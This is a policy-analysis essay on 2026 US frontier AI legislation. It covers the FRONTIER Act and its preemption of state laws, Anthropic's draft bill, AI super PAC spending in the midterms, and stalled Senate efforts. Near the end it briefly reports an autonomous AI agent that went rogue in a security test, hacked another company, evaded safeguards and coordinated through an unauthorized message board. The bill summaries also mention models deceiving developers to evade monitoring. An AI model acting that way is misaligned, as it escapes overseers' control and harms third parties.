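The states reply that waiting for Congress means having no rules. Fiefia said that Congress is so gridlocked that "they not only will not act, they can't act". The record supports him, though the White House is partly responsible, because its framework gave supporters of state frontier laws little reason to agree to a federal law. Gridlock explains why a state would want to act, but it does not settle whether Florida should decide how a California company develops AI.

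In Florida, some Republicans who were once willing to wait for Congress to act on AI seem to have become less so. In April, Perez expected Congress to address AI "soon", and Sam Garrison, his chosen successor, hoped that Washington would take the lead. By mid-November Garrison was Speaker, and he urged the House to treat the dangers of AI with urgency (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026, *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term*).

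## The bipartisan House bill on frontier AI and the dispute over state laws

In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress to override state frontier AI laws without replacing them with federal safety duties. Less than three months later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed limiting what states could demand of frontier developers in exchange for federal duties, some of them stricter than any state's. Their proposal led to the FRONTIER Act, which became the main House bill on catastrophic risk but has not left committee.

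### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, five months before the midterm elections, Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act for comment. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the draft would have required safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and protected whistleblowers at AI companies. It also set aside $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI systems. In return, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still have regulated how people use them. Three of the draft's four parts dealt mainly with jobs, cybersecurity and research.

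Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* praised the draft's outside audits most. Illinois's law, SB 315, has auditors check whether a company follows its own safety plan. The draft would also have had auditors judge whether the plan was good enough. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), whose lawyers had helped undo the moratorium deal in 2025, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it without narrower limits on states and somewhat stronger federal powers.

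Most of the opposition was to those limits. Liz Shuler, president of the labor federation AFL-CIO, and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation both rejected them, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Carson called tying the hands of state lawmakers "a generational mistake". A group of 203 state legislators asked Congress on June 16 to remove the limits. Opposition came from both parties, as the group included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). One of the signers was Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill the White House had opposed in February.

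House Democrats disagreed about the draft. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California supported it, but Ted Lieu and the other co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Lieu had earlier led the House's bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte.

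The best argument for accepting the deal was that waiting for a Democratic Congress to write something better would take months or years, and AI was advancing quickly. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose view Transformer summarized, thought the draft would at least start to build the federal institutions that AI regulation needs.

### What the FRONTIER Act requires

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which turned one part of the draft into a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill omits the draft's sections on jobs, research and cybersecurity, its whistleblower protections, and its $100 million a year for CAISI. A new Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department would run the system instead.

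The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in this table:

| Developer | Who counts | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
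| Large frontier | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; report every three months on risks from models used inside the company |
| Very large frontier | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed evaluator to judge, at least every six months, whether the safety plan is good enough |

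The bill's spending test would cover companies that the revenue tests in California and New York miss. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to those models.

The bill defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm must involve the model giving help with a weapon beyond what is publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or another serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. Developers must report incidents including the theft of a model, loss of control over it, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

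Each year, an auditor checks whether the company followed its plan. A licensed evaluator, which the bill calls an independent verification organization, decides whether the plan reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it. This standard is loose, because a company that expects its model to cure diseases could use that benefit to justify a good deal of danger.

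In June, an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would require companies to do whatever their evaluator thought necessary. The bill as introduced does not clearly require this. A company must describe how it will respond to each set of recommendations, and the evaluator then gives an opinion on whether the response is adequate. The Under Secretary may also make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might add that requirement.

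A company that breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A month-long violation could cost $30 million, while New York's law caps fines at $3 million. The US attorney general can sue, and so can any state attorney general who has signed up to receive the federal reports. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) compared a similar arrangement in the June draft to the Clean Air Act and called it "cooperative federalism".

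The June summary omitted the bill's strongest power. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can order the developer to stop releasing it, using it internally or developing it. A first order lasts up to 45 days and requires advance notice unless there is no time. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after finding again that the danger is imminent. A developer can ask the department for a quick hearing, but it cannot go to court until the order is final, except to bring constitutional claims. Violating an order costs up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so willfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

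The bill also makes this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit also protects developers. In June the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order like that would need written reasons, an expiry date and, eventually, a judge's review.

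### What states would give up

The FRONTIER Act bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. Rep. Lori Trahan's office named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws it meant. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill covers laws already in force, but the bill also forbids states to "enforce" such obligations, and its sponsors plainly meant to cover existing laws.

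States could keep laws that protect children, laws that apply to every business, rules for people and companies that use AI, and rules for state purchases of AI. They could probably also require a developer to be able to shut its models down, as SB 1047 would have done, because that duty falls outside the three areas.

These limits are narrower than those in the June draft, which covered all laws on AI development and worried child-safety advocates. But they are permanent, while the draft's limits would have expired after three years. The sponsors had met LawAI's two main conditions, narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

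Deadlines for incident reports show how much depends on whether a federal rule is a floor or a ceiling. The FRONTIER Act gives developers 72 hours. Suppose that a state, after a serious accident, decided that it wanted reports within 24 hours, sooner than California or New York requires them:

| State deadline | If the federal 72 hours is a floor | If the federal 72 hours is a ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
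| 15 days (California) | The developer reports within 72 hours, because the federal rule is stricter | The developer reports within 72 hours, and California cannot enforce its own rule |
| 72 hours (New York) | The developer meets both rules at once, and New York can enforce its own | The developer reports to Washington, and New York can sue only under the federal law |
| 24 hours (imaginary) | The developer reports to that state within 24 hours | The state's rule has no effect, and the developer has 72 hours |

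The ceiling restricts states very little at first, because the federal duties are stricter than California's and New York's on most points. It restricts them more once a state wants to go further. The June draft, for example, gave developers 15 days to report an incident. As a ceiling, that would have let them take five times as long as New York allows.

The bill's limits on states would also take effect before its requirements for developers. The limits have no start date, so they would apply as soon as the president signed the bill. Large developers would have up to a year to publish their safety plans, which SB 53 already requires. The duty to hire a licensed evaluator begins only after the Under Secretary has licensed one, so an administration that disliked the requirement could delay it by granting no licenses. The bill requires licensing rules within 180 days, but the Commerce Department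 was already months late with its guidance on state broadband money. The essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes how little the bill does to establish the office that would carry it out.

Supporters see the bill's reliance on outside evaluators as an advantage. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill the most promising proposal yet for governing frontier AI because it lets evaluators' methods change with the technology instead of fixing technical standards in law. This flexibility is a good reason to regulate AI through licensed evaluators, but it is less clearly a reason to stop states from trying other methods, especially before any evaluator has a license.

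### Why it stayed in committee

The Speaker sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action after that. The bill still gained support, going from five co-sponsors to 11 from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

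House committees and leaders were willing to act on other AI bills. The House Science Committee voted 29–0 for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which covers the government's own work on AI security. On September 16, the House voted 417–3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, the bill on data centers and electricity costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). That same day, Trahan and Don Beyer of Virginia led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders, which Trahan's office announced in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). The House left to campaign the next day.

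The FRONTIER Act had no easy way to the House floor. The fast procedure required a two-thirds majority, which the bill could not get if most Democrats opposed overriding state laws. The ordinary route depended on Speaker Johnson, who did not want Congress to police AI safety. Transformer had reported in June that Republican leaders were skeptical of the draft and that some senior Republicans thought its limits on states were too narrow. Obernolte and Trahan therefore could not change those limits to win over one party without making the other more hostile.

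The coming election probably made Democrats less willing to deal. Transformer wrote in June that House Democrats were reluctant to give Republicans a win before the midterms, and Axios predicted that the party would probably use its own framework if it won the House. But Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire" when he co-sponsored the bill, and wanted something that could pass in the current Congress. Democrats also objected to the bill itself, so it is hard to tell how much the election mattered. Their support would not have made Johnson schedule a vote anyway. Still, waiting was a reasonable bet for anyone who disliked the ceiling, because a Democratic majority could pass a bill in the House with fewer concessions to Republicans.

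### Anthropic's draft

On October 16, less than three weeks before the election, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing a few congressional offices a draft bill of its own. The draft would require safety plans, reports on new models and whistleblower protections, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. It resembles the FRONTIER Act in many ways but gives the government less power over a dangerous model:

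| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm that justifies blocking a model | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Causes that count | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; serious crimes by an unsupervised model; a model evading control | A biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading control |
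| Who can block it | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review later | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Other federal agencies | Cannot act on the same grounds | Cannot halt development, release or internal use |
| State rules it overrides | Risk disclosures, audits, incident reports | Risk disclosures, audits, incident reports |

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) criticized the draft for letting the government act only against a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. That criticism applies equally to the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same numerical thresholds. The bigger difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary stop a model at once and defend the decision afterward, while under Anthropic's draft the model stays in use until the government persuades a court. If a model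 were already attacking computer networks, it could do serious damage during even a few days of hearings.

Anthropic's draft angered safety advocates. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had backed SB 53, said it could make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is under current law, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that Anthropic was offering less than a compromise bill from the summer. He suspected an attempt to override state laws in the lame-duck session, while Republicans still controlled Congress.

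Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said its auditors would have better access to information than those in the FRONTIER Act. He thought it was weaker than that act in two important ways, because it gave the government almost no power to write detailed rules and made emergency shutdowns harder. But he pointed out that a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse both powers.

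Anthropic's wish for a judge to approve any shutdown is understandable, because the Pentagon banned the company in February and the federal government made it suspend its best models four months later. But the requirement would also serve the company's interests, and a rule written with Trump in mind would still apply under his successors.

Anthropic's draft is harder to defend on its treatment of states. The company endorsed SB 53 in 2025 and wrote in June 2026 that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Its draft would have overridden much of SB 53 in exchange for a federal law that Bullock, one of the draft's milder critics, considered weaker than the bill already before the House.

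Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied in a statement that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and that Congress should override state law only narrowly and in return for a stronger national policy. He promised to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. Lau and colleagues report that the company would also reconsider the thresholds. Cimino added that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any AI bill that does not limit regulation at either the state or the federal level. If he was right, the bill needed such a limit to win their votes, and Anthropic was willing to accept one.

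### Trahan's rewrite

After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to a Politico report summarized in Lau and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. It would also require more incident reports, and add disclosures and audits for "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. In a summary released on November 19, Trahan also said the bill would let more protective state laws stand, Broadband Breakfast reported in *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

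This makes the federal rules a minimum rather than a maximum. A state could require incident reports within 24 hours or audits stricter than the federal ones. Fiefia, who won a seat in Utah's Senate in November, could bring back HB 286, but the federal 72-hour deadline would still override its 15-day one. Some cases would be hard for courts to decide, because a state law can have stricter deadlines than the federal law but weaker audit requirements.

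The rewrite also removes most of what Republicans stood to gain from the deal. Obernolte wanted a single national standard, and his Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin of Indiana had warned in June against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". If the federal rules were only a minimum, companies would also have to follow those of any stricter state. By the end of November, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

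She could do that in the next House, where Democrats will hold at least 259 seats, far more than a majority. In the Senate they will have 56, so they will need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and then the signature of a president who has spent a year trying to stop states from regulating AI. Obernolte would help persuade business-minded Republicans, whose main reason to vote for new federal rules was to get rid of the state rules. Republicans who defended state powers in 2025, such as Josh Hawley, might find the new version easier to support than the old one, but none had endorsed it by early December.

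## Campaign money for and against AI regulation in the 2026 elections

While the FRONTIER Act sat in committee, people who stood to gain or lose from AI regulation spent heavily on the midterms, mostly through two networks. Leading the Future, whose main donors are OpenAI's president and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has taken $40 million from Anthropic, wants stricter rules. Together they spent about $117 million, based on figures in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. One prominent author of an AI safety law lost his primary after Leading the Future attacked him, but there is little sign that either network changed many votes or many legislators' positions.

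### The model the industry copied

A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, spent heavily in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how it collected a huge fund and used it to punish candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules and to support allies in both parties. The fund does not have to punish many candidates, because if a few lose after opposing the industry, other legislators may decide that regulating it isn't worth the risk.

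Fairshake's best-known target was Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, and it took credit when he lost his seat in 2024. A major bill on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, later became law, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Brown might have lost anyway, since Trump carried Ohio in 2024, but the threat of similar spending works as long as other legislators believe the money beat him. That threat is probably less convincing now. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate and he won, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026).

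In November 2025, Weigel noticed a weakness in the AI industry's imitation of Fairshake. Only a small minority of Americans own cryptocurrency, and few others had a reason to care who paid for Fairshake's advertisements. But populist anger at AI was already growing, so a candidate could campaign against the industry's money.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future started in August 2025. Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, had advised Fairshake. The group backs Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes its mission as opposing policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority" or delay AI's benefits. Its main demand is a single national framework for AI, but it does not oppose every state law. Vlasto told CNBC that the group supported the final, weaker version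 of New York's RAISE Act.

The group said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee's filing with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) showed only $50.3 million, according to HR NEWS (2026). The larger number probably included pledges and money held elsewhere in the network. The announced total may have mattered more than the bank balance because the group relies on intimidation.

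By the start of November 2026, filings showed $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's two founders (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*). The founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). These donors have a lot of money at stake, because OpenAI would have to comply with any frontier AI law, and Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI and put billions of dollars into AI startups.

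The suppliers who did the work are harder to identify. American Mission and Think Big paid $17.4 million and $21.3 million to two Delaware companies for advertising, consulting and other services, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained in May that this hid the real suppliers. Leading the Future says its practices are legal. The FEC did not have enough commissioners to rule on the complaint.

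### Public First and Anthropic's money

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Public First's central organization, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. It said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

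| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main organization | A super PAC | A nonprofit, Public First Action |
| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen Horowitz, its founders and the Brockmans | Anthropic |
| Position on state AI laws | A national framework should replace them | Congress should override them only with stronger safeguards |
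| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The spending figures in the table come from NDTV Profit and are not quite comparable with the filings. White's tracker, which Stan cites, shows $79 million of AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races. Part of the difference is probably spending on state elections and on advertising about AI policy that named no candidate.

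Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic has as clear a commercial interest in AI policy as Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz do. WYSU (2026) reported that it competes with OpenAI for funding, staff and customers, and that both companies were planning to sell shares to the public. A company known for caution can gain when the law requires all companies to be cautious, and the chip export controls that Anthropic supports would hold back its Chinese competitors. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reported that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

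In February, Anthropic (2026) denied that it backed the policies for its own benefit, arguing that they would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself. It also wanted transparency rules to cover only developers of the most powerful models, which would spare most small competitors. That is a fair answer to the charge that it wants to crush startups, though the policies could still help it against OpenAI or Chinese companies.

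When it made the second gift, Anthropic (2026) stated that Public First Action could not use either donation to influence an election. The February announcement had not mentioned this condition, and Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) had reported that the money would support candidates. The gifts could still help Public First's campaigns, because a nonprofit with $40 million for public education can use more of its other donations on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the network's bipartisan super PAC, which could spend it on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

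Several smaller groups also spent or pledged money. Guardrails Alliance, which started in June to oppose the industry's super PACs, spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and Republican Aaron Flint of Montana, both of whom lost. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state contests. Innovation Council Action, a group close to Trump, promised $100 million, which seemed to be a response to the White House's annoyance that Leading the Future also backed Democrats. Nearly three months later, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record of any spending by the group.

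### Advertisements that left out AI

Leading the Future planned from the start to run advertisements about jobs and immigration, even if they never mentioned AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns by groups in both networks and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI.

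Leading the Future and Public First's affiliates also both funded pro-Trump messages for some candidates and anti-Trump messages for others. Leading the Future funded messages telling Utah Democrats that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA" and telling Texas Republicans that Chris Gober was a "MAGA warrior". Public First's affiliates did much the same in Texas for Democrat Colin Allred and Republican Carlos De La Cruz.

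This makes it hard to infer voters' views on AI policy from the results. A candidate who wins with the help of such advertisements may feel grateful to the network, but the voters have not endorsed its position on AI, and many won't know it has one.

### Alex Bores in New York

In November 2025 Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target. He was one of several Democrats seeking an open House seat in Manhattan. The group opposed him largely because he had wanted a stricter RAISE Act than the one Governor Hochul accepted, CNBC reported. But it attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir, according to Transformer. Bores said he had left over Palantir's contracts with immigration authorities.

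HR NEWS reported that Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him and Public First spent about $13.2 million for him. Later accounts put Public First's spending at $15 million. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on this candidate, more than two-fifths of their primary spending.

Bores lost on June 23. With 85% of votes counted, he had 35% and Micah Lasher, another state Assembly member, had 39.1%. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash nearly won him the seat. Calvin wants other candidates to believe this, but Weigel had also described Bores as far behind when the attacks began.

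The effect of the attacks is impossible to separate from that of the larger sum Public First spent supporting Bores. Hochul, former mayor Michael Bloomberg and the retiring congressman also supported Lasher, and a Bloomberg-backed super PAC spent $10 million to help him. Leading the Future's attacks may have caused Bores's defeat or may be the reason he came close.

The industry gained little from the outcome. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, and unlike Bores he supports a moratorium on data centers, according to a report reprinted by Encode AI. Leading the Future did not name Bores in its election-night statement. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June.

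### Valerie Foushee in North Carolina and Chris Gober in Texas

Public First had more success with Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won her Democratic primary in March after Jobs and Democracy spent $1.62 million to support her. The network, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, helped defeat Nida Allam, a progressive who had promised to take on the AI lobby. The Nation (2026) complained that AI companies on both sides were opposing candidates like Allam.

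Foushee was still a useful ally because she co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, whose leaders had rejected the Great American AI Act. The primary was close enough that $1.62 million could plausibly have decided it. It is probably the strongest candidate for a race that AI money changed, though nobody can show that it did.

Gober's race shows the other approach, backing a likely winner. American Mission spent $747,550 to help him in a Texas Republican primary, which he won without a run-off on March 3 with Trump's endorsement. Transformer concluded that the race had never been close. American Mission's network supplied more than three-quarters of AI-related spending in Texas congressional races through mid-March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Public First backed three candidates in the state, all of whom went to run-offs. Transformer was unsure which strategy was shrewder.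 Backing a sure winner earns goodwill and a victory to announce, while backing a candidate in a close race may change who wins the seat.

### Darline Graham in South Carolina

The Leading the Future network spent heavily in one competitive general election, the Senate race in South Carolina. American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to the network, spent $4.8 million to support Republican Senator Darline Graham. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but the seat looked increasingly vulnerable by the autumn.

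Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that Andrews's technology proposals were about protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools. Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

Carson said the defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". Supporting data centers may have hurt the candidate, but Democrats also won that night in other places where Republicans had seemed safe. The network began spending late, when she was already in trouble, so her defeat does not prove that its money backfired.

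### The retreat after the primaries

On October 29, Sledge published an analysis of federal spending records and independent race ratings. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, and Public First had spent $1.1 million. The 5% excludes the final week, but including it would not have raised the figure much, since the whole $4.8 million for Graham was about 6% of the $79 million in White's tracker.

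Sledge attributes the retreat mainly to public anger about data centers and jobs. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC was helping. Guardrails Alliance, which opposes the industry's super PACs, paid for the poll. Any such effect in an election would also depend on voters knowing who is behind a group with a name like Think Big.

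Trouble with donors is another likely reason. Brockman had planned to give another $25 million but dropped the idea after OpenAI employees objected. He wrote that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction", according to a New York Times report quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said in October that he would not give again. The same month, OpenAI's Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

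Leading the Future still had money to spend, however, with $34 million available in October and just over $20 million left after the election. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the group had always preferred primaries, where it thought it could do more to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. This makes sense in a safe seat, where the primary usually decides who goes to Congress. A group that wants allies in both parties also has reason to avoid the races that decide which party controls Congress. The focus on safe seats began before the Bores race, so backlash explains it less well than it explains the group's quiet autumn.

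### Whether the money changed votes

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%, but these figures mostly reflect which candidates each network chose to back. White shows that Fairshake's claimed 92% success rate was misleading because Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

Losses are also weak evidence of the money's effect. Candidates backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the 12 competitive races with results by the morning after the election, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. But the largest sums in such races supported Republicans, in a year when voters turned against the party. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites, so party seems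 to have mattered more there than a candidate's position on AI. A fair test would compare similar candidates with and without the money, which these tallies do not do.

### Whether it changed legislators' behavior

Donors got less loyalty for their money than they might have expected. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida. He then came out in favor of state AI regulation. McAdams, one of its top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said that AI "could also destroy our kids". Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 of support, stressed American innovation and competitiveness, but he may have held those views before he received the support.

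The same doubt applies to Public First. The candidates it backed already supported some form of regulation. They included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI laws, and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, who had introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. If the network affected policy, it did so by helping these candidates reach or stay in Congress, and most of them might have won without it.

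Fear of the industry's money is harder to measure, because a legislator who decides not to sponsor a bill leaves no record. Bores's defeat does not seem to have frightened everyone. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act introduced their bills exactly one month later. Sledge said in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that by the autumn some candidates were competing to look tougher on AI than their opponents. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money.

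Sledge also suggested that the networks may only want "a few friends in Congress", since a few members can be enough to stop regulation. Leading the Future's spokesman made a similar point after the election, saying that AI regulation could not pass without 60 votes in the Senate. But the group also needs 60 votes for its own goal, a national framework that overrides state laws. If its allies in Congress only block bills, the laws in California, New York and Illinois stay in force.

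## The Senate's failed attempts to act in September 2026

In September 2026, less than two months before the midterm elections, warnings from inside the AI industry pushed senators of both parties to try to legislate on catastrophic risk. They worked on four measures in about three weeks, but the Senate voted on none of them. Two reached the floor, where a single Republican blocked each one. The House, which would also have had to act, left on September 17 to campaign.

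### The warnings and the House's departure

In July, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had gone rogue during a security test and hacked into another company, according to Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, an interview with Senator Mark Warner. Later reports described OpenAI's agents evading safeguards and coordinating through an unauthorized message board. Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, the lawmakers behind the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, then asked the leading companies to agree to pace their work and let outsiders verify it, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*.

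In the week of September 7, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned. One of his reasons was that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him that day, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). AI-related stocks fell worldwide the following Monday.

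Senate Majority Leader John Thune told AP that he spoke to Democrat Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota on the night of September 12 about a "path forward" for a bill they were already writing. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on television the next day that Congress should not rush, and by Monday President Trump was calling the fears a hoax.

Before Coxon resigned, Johnson had already canceled the House's votes for the last two weeks of September. After the resignation, a group of House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. Johnson rejected an "emergency session" and repeated his warning about China, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. He kept to his schedule, and the House stayed in recess until November 9. Anything the Senate passed during those weeks was unlikely to become law unless he called members back.

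### The draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar

Thune and Klobuchar were writing a bill with Ted Cruz. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called it the most likely vehicle for action that year. Thune decides what reaches the Senate floor, and Cruz, as chair of the Commerce Committee, decides what it marks up.

Thune and Klobuchar had introduced an earlier version in 2023, and a Senate committee approved it in the last Congress. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that during the new talks, Cruz canceled a markup planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. At one point the three senators were close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk.

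Coxon's resignation gave the talks new momentum. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the senators might introduce their bill as early as the following week. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse (2026) described the effort as largely motivated by the resignation, but the resignation can only explain the new urgency, since the project was almost three years old.

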